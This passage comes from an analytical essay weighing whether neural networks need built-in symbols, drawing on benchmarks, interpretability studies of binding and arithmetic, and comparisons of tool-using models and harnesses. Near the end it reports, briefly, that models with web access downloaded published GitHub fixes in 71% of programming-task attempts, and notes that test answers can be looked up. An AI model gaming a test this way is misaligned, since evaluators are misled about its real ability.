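| None | 75.6% |
| No training on hidden objects | 68.7% |
| Objects in different frames cannot attend to each other directly | 55.1% |
| Patches of the image instead of objects | 32.4% |
| Plain layers instead of attention | 9.9% |

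Most of the improvement came from attention and from dividing the scene into objects. These are inductive biases of the kind Bengio and Battaglia's group had asked for, and they are much weaker than a set of rules about how objects behave. Scale does not explain the success, since the full version had 15 million weights and the version with plain layers had 20 million.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, however, reports that two other networks did worse on CLEVR when they received a list of objects instead of the whole image.

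The CLEVRER results are a strong counterexample to the idea that hybrids generally have an advantage in reasoning, because the hybrids had more help. NS-DR trained on the correct labels for the objects and the correct program for each question, and DCL also had the programs. Aloe had only the answers. Aloe also worked without modification on two other tests, while moving NS-DR to a new test could mean rewriting its logic engine. On ACRE, a test of finding causes, Aloe scored 94% and the best hybrid scored 67%.

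A better hybrid might still have won, because NS-DR and DCL also relied on neural networks to predict how the objects would move, and a logic engine can't correct a bad prediction. All the systems trained on videos like those in the test, so the comparison shows little about how well any of them would handle unfamiliar scenes.

### NetHack

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and has to survive for thousands of moves. A NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference was open to trained networks, hand-written programs and combinations of the two. According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), symbolic programs beat deep reinforcement learning by a large margin, but no entry came close to winning the game. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the median score of the symbolic entries was more than four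 times that of the neural ones.

The winner, AutoAscend, is a good example of the hand-built knowledge that Sutton advises against. *LuckyMera* (2023) describes it as a set of strategies, each handling one kind of behaviour and chosen by priority. Its win is evidence for symbols, but weaker evidence for hybrids, because AutoAscend was symbolic.

Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap between neural networks and symbolic programs. They changed AutoAscend to record which strategy it was using, collected a large set of its games and trained neural networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier ones by 127% when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when it could also learn by playing. But it still fell short of the best symbolic programs, and they found that scaling alone would not close the gap.

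In 2023, NetHack fitted the advocates' predictions well. A hand-written symbolic program kept its lead over neural networks trained on its games, so the networks had also relied on symbolic methods through their training data. But even the larger networks in that study were built for a single game and lacked the general knowledge of a language model.

Language models' general knowledge was not enough to solve NetHack at first. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on six games without special training. The models did reasonably well on the easier games, but all of them were "very far from solving" NetHack. They did even worse when given images of the game.

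The test still had a reputation for difficulty in October 2026, when the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* asked students to build agents for BALROG and warned them not to expect a high NetHack score from their agents or themselves. That warning was written for a class exercise and doesn't measure how well the best agents perform. The 2024 scores are also too old to show what agents can do now that they can often work through software tasks lasting a day or more. The NetHack results therefore support the advantage claim up to about 2024, but they can't show that the advantage has lasted.

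Most of the tests that critics cited were easy for people. A neural network's failure to win NetHack is much less revealing than failure on those tests, because most people can't win the game either.

### A horse riding an astronaut

Critics found a more vivid example in image generators. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Marcus and a co-author tested it informally with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One request, for a horse riding an astronaut, became well known. A system that only matches words to familiar pictures will tend to put the astronaut on the horse. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared DALL-E to a "bag-of-words model", which ignores how words fit together.

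Compositionality in image generators is an unusually fair test of the claim that AI had stalled, because Marcus chose the subject himself. He explained in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that when he says AI has hit a wall, he mainly means compositionality. If image generators had kept making the same errors, he could reasonably have claimed to be right.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that the problem would go away within three years. Alexander thought that slightly better language models would solve most of it, perhaps in a few months. Vitor thought it would require a real internal model of the world, and that truly solving it might be as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed on five descriptions:

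- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

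An image generator had ten attempts at each. To win, Alexander needed at least one completely correct picture for three of the five descriptions. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history:

| Date | Image generator | Descriptions it got right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
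| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with the bet's judge agreeing that he had won |

Alexander was right about the outcome but too optimistic about the timing. He announced victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but withdrew the claim when Surge AI disagreed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They gave a 90% chance that an image generator would win the bet by the end of 2023, but none did.

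The images were also sometimes hard to judge. A reader gave Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, one more than Alexander did. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Edwin Chen of Surge AI complained that most of the red basketballs looked orange. By June 2025, ChatGPT 4o had got all five descriptions right at the first attempt, so such details hardly mattered.

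In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the specific bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. He had a point, because ChatGPT still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a fox in lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and thought a system that drew one part at a time and checked its work would do better. He admitted he couldn't prove it.

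Image generators have improved further since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is one picture, and people are more likely to share successes than failures. But it includes the combination that critics used as an example in 2022, as part of a longer chain that was probably uncommon in the training data.

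We can't tell from the bet how much of the improvement came from scale. The image generators came from different companies and years, so their size, training data and design probably all changed together, and nobody tested the effects of these changes separately. The five descriptions had also been public since 2022, so a company could have trained on similar pictures. That might help explain a correct picture of a llama with a bell on its tail, but it less convincingly explains steady progress on many other unusual requests.

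The result is strong evidence against the stall claim, whatever caused the improvement. On the ability that Marcus said he mainly had in mind, image generators went from failing all five descriptions to passing all five in three years, and they were still improving almost a year later. The result is weaker evidence against the built-in claim, because an image generator could contain components that users can't detect from its pictures.

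## Have neural networks learned symbol-like mechanisms of their own?

Language models have learned mechanisms that work much like variables and rules, although nobody designed them to. This is strong evidence, at least for simple tasks, against the claim that such mechanisms must be built in. But the mechanisms are only approximate, and they make mistakes that ordinary code would not.

Correct answers alone can't show how a network reached them, so the evidence comes from studies that look inside trained networks.

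### How researchers find a mechanism

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word, called an activation. Researchers can record these lists and overwrite them. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activations.
2. Run it on a second text that differs in one respect, such as the name of a country.
3. Copy the activations for one word from the second run into the first, and leave everything else alone.
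4. Ask the model a question and check whether its answer changes in the way the researchers predicted.

The copying matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. For example, an activation might reveal that a sentence is about France without affecting the answer. Careful researchers also make random changes of the same size, which should have no effect, and remove the suspected components to see whether the network still works without them.

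### Two people and two cities

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told language models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lives. To answer, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person, which is a form of binding, like linking the variable y to 12.

Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis was that the model gives each pair a tag, which is itself a list of numbers, and adds it to the activations:

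activation for France = France + tag 1

activation for Thailand = Thailand + tag 2

Alice's tag matches tag 1, and Bob's matches tag 2. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the cities. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags, D = tag 2 − tag 1, by averaging over 500 samples. They then added D to one country and subtracted it from the other:

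France + tag 1 + D = France + tag 2

Thailand + tag 2 − D = Thailand + tag 1

The text is still the same, but France now has the tag that matches Bob. The model should therefore put Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. With a LLaMA model of about 30 billion weights, this kind of swap worked almost every time:

| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
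|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random change to the countries | 98% | 100% |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the original text. The test compared only the two answers that the text allowed, so a score of 0% means the model always chose the other one. Swapping both sets of tags restores the correct answers, because each person again matches the original country. This pattern is hard to explain unless the model uses the tags.

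The tags are also fairly abstract. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from a task about coloured shapes and used them in a version of the capitals task with three people. The model got 71% right, compared with 88% with the task's own tags and 31% with random ones. The method worked on every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and worked better as the models got larger, as believers in scaling would hope.

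But the model can confuse these tags when they are similar, which doesn't happen with variables in a program. When Feng and Steinhardt made two tags very similar, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

Later work found more limits. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models have commonly been found to bind things by their order, matching the second box with the second fruit. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that this works well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend on two other mechanisms. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same weakness in a small Google model. Most of these experiments use short, artificial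 texts. Even *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies changing bindings, covers only a single swap between boxes.

### Rules that work for any word

A rule has to apply to new cases. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with patterns such as ABA. A model might see "river lamp river" and "cloud fork cloud", and then have to complete "stone glove". The test suits this dispute because Marcus and others used patterns of this kind with seven-month-old infants in 1999, and researchers have cited the results as evidence that people process symbols.

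Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, got 95% right with randomly chosen words. Each layer of a transformer applies attention several times in parallel, through components called heads, and Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that do most of the work:

1. In the early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
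2. In the middle layers, other heads use these marks to predict that the next word should be an A.
3. In the later layers, a third group finds the A in the unfinished example, which is "stone", and the model writes it.

The last step is very similar to what a program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To check the first step, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "river lamp river" and "lamp river river". Both end in "river", but that word is the A in the first pattern and the B in the second. Copying the early heads' output from one example into the other pushed the model towards the answer that the source example's rule would give. Since the last word was the same in both, the output must have carried the word's role in the pattern.

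Yang and colleagues also removed the heads, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the least relevant heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were gone, so the model depends on the first group for this task. The output of that group still contained some information about the particular words, however, so the A and B were not perfectly abstract.

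One possible explanation is that the transformer's designers had already done the hard part, since attention is a way of looking things up. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this in November by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. They measured how symbolic each network was by changing the activation for the last word of the example:

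new activation = old activation − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the network represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one that ABB would give. Li and Webb call the share of answers that switch the flip rate. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
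| Vocabulary of 50 words | 0% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 2 rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, 10 rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 words or more | Close to 100% |

The networks trained with 100 words and two rules could already do the task, but they relied on statistics about the words. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had mastered the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply.

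The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three features of the transformer one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then removed attention altogether and trained a multilayer perceptron, the type of network that had failed Marcus's copying task. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long as the transformer to learn the task.

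One of their experiments closely resembles the copying task. During training, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, as Marcus's network never saw a 1 in the last place. Li and Webb then reversed the roles. Perceptrons trained with a vocabulary of 100 words did badly, but those trained with 10,000 words got everything right.

The result is striking, but the perceptron had advantages that Marcus's network lacked. It represented a word by the same learned list of numbers wherever the word appeared, whereas his network had a separate node for each digit in each position. It also trained on five million sequences. The small networks identified the rule in a similar way to Llama3-70B but applied it differently.

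### Editing a sentence inside a model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbolic structure in a wider range of tasks. One of them was Paul Smolensky, a co-author of the 1986 chapter on pencil and paper. In 1990 Smolensky had proposed a formula for storing a symbolic structure in a list of numbers, and they used a version of it:

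activation ≈ W(word₁ ⊗ role₁ + word₂ ⊗ role₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, so "doctor" as the subject of a sentence gets a different result from "doctor" as the object. W and b convert the total into the format the network uses.

The formula fitted well. McCoy and colleagues took GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model, and replaced its activations for the input with the formula's output. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

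They also edited the model's internal representation of its input. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then continued as if the economists were polite. In the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

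In most cases, the formula also worked for combinations that McCoy and colleagues had left out when fitting it. This suggests the model combines words with roles systematically rather than storing every pair separately.

A 90% success rate is impressive for edits to a network, but a program that stored the sentence symbolically would succeed every time. Another result suggests that the structure is noisy. McCoy and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct sentences from the activation at the full stop. For one layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the second network reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences exactly from the real activations, but 96% from the cleaner versions that the formula produced.

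The method's main weakness is that the researchers had to choose the possible roles themselves, which is much easier for short artificial sentences than for ordinary writing. Networks with this kind of structure also still fail tests of new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the structure only for combinations in its training data.

### How language models add

Addition is a harder case for the symbolic interpretation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion weights add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100. The position of the number a on a dial that turns every T is given by two values:

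cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

To add two numbers, a model in effect turns the dials. For 27 + 58, the dial for 10 starts at 7 and moves forward by 8, past zero to 5, the last digit of the answer. The dial for 100 moves from 27 to 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the activation for one of the numbers with their mathematical description of it. In GPT-J, one of the three models, the substitute had about 86% as much effect on the answer as copying in the real activation. The models' method of adding is general, because the same turn works from any starting point, but it doesn't involve adding digits and carrying. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a different account, in which models combine many rules of thumb instead of following a single procedure. Either way, GPT-J got only 80.5% of these simple sums right.

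Longer numbers show more clearly how the learned methods differ from exact rules. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, which gives

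14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The correct procedure rounds the continuous value down and carries 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations follow the unrounded value, and they argue that noise affects the model's estimate of it. The noise does little harm at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can easily push the estimate above 2, making the digit one too high. They conclude that the model's arithmetic is "not purely symbolic".

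Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the numbers or carrying incorrectly when a column added up to 9 or 10.

The carrying errors were largely independent. If a model has probability p of making an error in each column where the carry is a close call, its chance of getting all n of those columns right is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns, so with a hypothetical error rate of 2%, the chance is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%. An exact rule makes no errors, however long the numbers are.

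Multiplication matters more for judging Marcus's predictions, because he was unusually specific about his doubts in Noema. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without writing out any steps, most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the best cannot do five-digit ones. Models do much better when they write out the steps. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplication problems right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, which is close to reliable but still short of a calculator's 100%.

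### Needing symbols and needing to build them in

Both sides can cite these studies as support. Yang and colleagues say their results contradict the view, which they attribute to Marcus among others, that networks need innate symbol processing for human-like abstract reasoning. They add that the results could also vindicate the older view that such reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing, since the network had to develop its own.

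These two readings are compatible because one is about whether abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, and the other is about whether designers have to build them in.

| Source | Does reasoning need something like symbols? | Do designers have to build them in? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020 | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
| Marcus in Noema, 2022 | Yes | Something innate must make them learnable |
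| Browning and LeCun, 2022 | Yes, for human-like AI | No |
| Hinton, 2020 | No, symbols exist only in the outside world | No |

The evidence is fairly clear that symbol manipulation doesn't have to be built in, because one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. LLaMA learned its tags, and Llama3-70B learned which heads handle A and B, without anyone specifying them. Browning and LeCun were right that a network could learn to manipulate symbols, for binding and simple rules. The weaker claim from Noema, that learning to do so requires something innate, survives, as it was almost bound to, but Li and Webb's perceptron shows that the innate part may need to contain very little.

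An advocate of symbols could object that the networks got their symbols from the training data. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. They think symbols describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve well, but that the networks solve them approximately by other means. The objection has some force against Li and Webb, whose examples all followed explicit rules, but the claim that symbols must be built in is about a system's design, not its training data.

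It is much less clear whether reasoning needs symbols. Removing heads from Llama3-70B shows that this model needs them for this task, but another network might do the task differently. Some of Li and Webb's networks at first relied on statistics about the words instead. Several unrelated models have developed similar mechanisms, which suggests that the mechanisms are useful but doesn't prove that they are necessary. Hinton could also reply that a tag made of numbers is still just part of a big vector.

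In 2020, Marcus proposed testing whether the parts of a successful network map onto symbol manipulation. Researchers have found only a partial match, so this test doesn't settle the dispute either. McCoy and colleagues favour a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks approximate symbol systems but never fully become them. This view fits the evidence best, since the edits to GPT-OSS-20b usually worked but sometimes failed.

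It is still an open question whether symbols must be built in for a narrower purpose, which is to let a system learn as much as people do from as little data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas language models train on trillions. McCoy and colleagues accept that some built-in tendency towards symbols might be needed to match people in this way.

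## Do tool-using models show that neural networks needed symbols?

Tool use shows that neural networks do better with access to symbols, as both sides expected, but not that symbols produced most of their recent progress. Marcus has twice claimed vindication from tool-using systems, in July 2025 because leading models scored higher with tools, and in April 2026 because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, surrounds its language model with a lot of ordinary code. But when researchers change one part of such a system at a time, improving the model usually makes more difference than improving the tools or the surrounding code.

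### One multiplication, done two ways

Suppose someone asks a language model how many screws there are in 4,837 boxes of 6,291. With a Python tool, the process goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, adds a description of the tool to the model's input, including the format for calling it.
2. The model writes text as usual, but this time the text is a call: `print(4837 * 6291)`.
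3. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and passes the code to Python.
4. Python runs the code and returns 30429567.
5. The harness adds this number to the model's input as text, and the model carries on writing from there.

The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call. Models use search engines and file-editing programs in the same way. Only text passes between the network and the tool, and the network's weights don't change.

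Without the tool, the model can write out the steps:

4,837 × 6,000 = 29,022,000

4,837 × 200 = 967,400

4,837 × 90 = 435,330

4,837 × 1 = 4,837

total = 30,429,567

Without a tool, the network has to predict every digit, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Even GPT-5 got a few multiplications wrong when it reasoned at length, whereas Python would get all of them right.

Either way, the tool does only the part of the job that follows exact rules, and the network has to work out that the question calls for multiplication. If the network tells Python to add the numbers instead, Python returns the correct sum, 11,128, but that doesn't answer the question.

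### How models learned to call tools

Tool use went from research experiments to a commercial product in under two years. In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted what it found. It learned by imitating people doing the same task and from people's ratings of its answers. In late 2022, PAL used a few examples in the prompt, with no extra training, to show a model how to turn a word problem into Python.

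Toolformer, a model Meta introduced in early 2023, learned for itself where a tool would help. It inserted trial calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text. A program ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. The model then trained on the text containing those calls. Later in 2023, OpenAI released Code Interpreter to ChatGPT users, which let ChatGPT write and run Python.

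Newer models learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. According to the announcement *Grok 4* (2025), xAI trained the model this way to use a code interpreter and a web browser, and the model chooses its own search queries.

Marcus has argued that companies build the capacity to use Python into their systems and that the systems do not learn it. He is right about the interpreter, which engineers supply, but not about the skill of using it. Toolformer and Grok 4 both learned when to make a tool call and what to put in it.

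### The case from o3 and Grok 4

Grok 4, released in July 2025, was tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the model scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same problem, scored 44.4%.

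Days later, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) concluded from xAI's graph of the results that extra computing power for training was bringing diminishing returns, with scores still far from the maximum. He also concluded that symbolic tools improved the scores dramatically. He suspected that a lot of recent progress came from better use of such tools rather than from scaling.

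In another of his examples, ChatGPT tried to fill in a crossword grid without running code and reported the word "REACT" where the grid read "RCRCT". OpenAI's o3, which could write and run a program, built similar grids faster than he could. He also cited an Apple study in which models that could not use code failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi.

Marcus quoted François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, to support the claim that these systems are neurosymbolic. Chollet had written that combining a code interpreter with a language model is "obviously" neurosymbolic, as AlphaGo was, and that "these are universally accepted definitions". The definition is standard but not universally accepted, since Belle and Marcus themselves later left open how to classify a Python interpreter.

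The bigger problem is that Grok 4's tools included internet search as well as Python, so some of the 13-point gain probably came from looking up facts. That part of the gain is weak evidence on whether networks need symbols to reason, even if Marcus calls a search engine symbolic.

xAI also reported higher scores with Python on two school mathematics competitions, which Marcus cited as further support. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, an assessment that xAI paid for, advises readers to disregard those scores. The competitions expect people to work by hand, and code makes some of the problems easy. One asks how many ordered triples of positive whole numbers, none larger than 729, have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. No model had solved it by hand at the time, but a short program can simply check all 387 million triples. Python clearly helps here, but it does so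 by replacing a hard problem with an easy one.

### The case from Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, as reported in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. In April, Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* used the leak to make a stronger claim than he had made about Grok 4. He pointed to 3,167 lines in a file called print.ts, which held if-then rules with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He thought the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it instantly. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

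Those lines make up about 0.6% of the leaked code, but their number doesn't show how much they contribute. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming assistants, gives a better idea of what the rest does. The harness assembles the model's instructions from 12 to 15 sections. It has 43 tools but describes only some of them to the model at first, which shortens the instructions. It also condenses the conversation when the available space is nearly full, and checks whether the model has permission before it takes an action.

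The tools a programming assistant uses manipulate symbols in the ordinary sense, and the assistant would work badly without them. But the neural network, not the tools, diagnoses why a program fails and determines how to repair it. The network also selects which file to open and which test to run.

The permission checks are better evidence for Marcus, because they bear on the trust claim. Claude Code first compares an action with fixed patterns, then has a language model judge the risk, and can then ask the user. So Anthropic doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone, and the first stage uses the sort of explicit rules that Marcus recommends. But the second stage is another neural network, and companies also restrict what their most trusted employees can do.

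Marcus called Claude Code's symbolic code "a mess" and described neurosymbolic AI as only the first of the four steps he had set out in 2020.

### Was this what the two sides had predicted?

The most common reply to Marcus was that his standard for vindication was too easy to meet. In a Hacker News discussion of his 2025 essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader wrote that if giving a model Python was a win for Marcus's side, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. WebGPT came out even earlier, before Marcus's Nautilus essay about deep learning hitting a wall.

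But Marcus's proposal is older than that. He never wanted to abandon deep learning, and in his 2018 paper he wrote that it should be "one tool among many". When asked in May 2026 why he treated the use of harnesses as a failure by AI companies, he replied that he didn't. He said he had always argued that neurosymbolic tools must be "part of the solution", and that he expected people to forget they had ever disagreed.

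According to Marcus, Hinton told an audience in 2018 that building a hybrid was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of making an electric car. Hinton said that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus thinks that Code Interpreter does exactly what Hinton called a mistake, and that Hinton's influence delayed such tools by years.

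He is right if the interpreter counts as part of the AI, because companies have then built a program into it. If the interpreter is a separate tool, like a calculator, tool use fits the pencil-and-paper view that Hinton and his colleagues published in 1986. Using the interpreter would then not show that the network itself contains a symbolic engine, just as using a calculator does not show that a person's brain contains one.

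Today's systems also reverse the arrangement in the screwdriver comparison. In 2018 Marcus pictured deep learning as one of the tools, specialising in perception, but now the language model picks the tool, writes the code and interprets the result. The harness is technically a program that calls a network, like Kautz's second type of hybrid, but it mostly carries out the network's decisions. Marcus noted this in 2025, when he wrote that leaving language models at the core might be a mistake.

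He also responds to the point that the network writes the code. He argues that a model's programs still depend heavily on their similarity to its training examples, so the code can be buggy or wrong on unfamiliar problems. This is a fair warning, but it also means that the interpreter can't make up for a weak network.

Marcus deserves credit for recommending the combination early, and Hinton's 2018 remark looks poor. But the success of models that use Python is almost no evidence about whether networks need built-in symbols, because both sides expected it. Marcus's stronger claim, that tools and harnesses explain recent progress better than the models do, is much easier to test.

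### The same model with and without tools

Several companies have tested the same model on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools, which allows a direct comparison. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives figures for Grok 4's rivals in 2025. The newer scores come from Anthropic and from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which copies DeepSeek's own results.

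| Model | Year | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools helped every model, so the modest form of the advantage claim holds here. But the 2026 models all did better without tools than Grok 4 did with them. The best score without tools in the table more than doubled in about fourteen months, so the plateau Marcus saw in xAI's graph didn't last.

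We can split the improvement from Grok 4 without tools to Fable 5.1 with tools, which is 39.6 points, into two steps. The shares depend on which step comes first:

| Order | Better model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model, then add tools | 35.5 points (90%) | 4.1 points (10%) |
| Add tools, then change the model | 26.4 points (67%) | 13.2 points (33%) |

The model therefore accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because the two companies supplied different tools. The questions have also been available since January 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

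Tools can also inflate scores, because a model with a search engine may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access downloaded the published fix from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 71% of their attempts at programming tasks. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions and marks an answer wrong if the model appears to have looked it up.

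A newer mathematics test avoids most of these problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 49 research-level questions taken from papers that appeared in June 2026, after the model's training data ended. Opus 5 got 90.8% right without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions. It also earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or a harness.

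These comparisons remove tools only while the model is answering. They don't show how much its training relied on programs, for example to check its answers or generate problems. Marcus suspects that most modern models learn partly from the output of symbolic rules, and companies publish few details. If he is right, symbols contributed even to the scores achieved without tools. But the model would still have gained the ability through training, contrary to the claim that it had to be built in.

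### The same harness with different models

Anthropic also tested several models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which is very simple and whose only tool lets the model type commands. The test, FrontierBench, consists of 74 difficult tasks done at a computer's command line, in areas such as computational biology and physics simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.7%, and its successor, Opus 5, scored 44.4%.

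Both models used the same harness, so the hand-written rules around the models can't explain why the score more than doubled. Scaling may not explain all of the difference, because Opus 5 may have had better training as well as more of it. Marcus's choice between scaling and symbols leaves out that possibility.

### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and Han tested Marcus's explanation of Claude Code almost directly, although that wasn't their aim. They ran seven models in the Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode harnesses, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of three models solved, with commas separating repeated runs.

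| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

Scores vary far more between models than between harnesses. On the other tasks, which were easier and about ten times as numerous, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by only 0.2 points on average across four models. Yet Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

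Liu and Han also compared pairs of runs on the 45 hardest tasks. Typically, 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail when they changed the harness, the same share as when they reran an identical system. When they changed the model, 26% switched.

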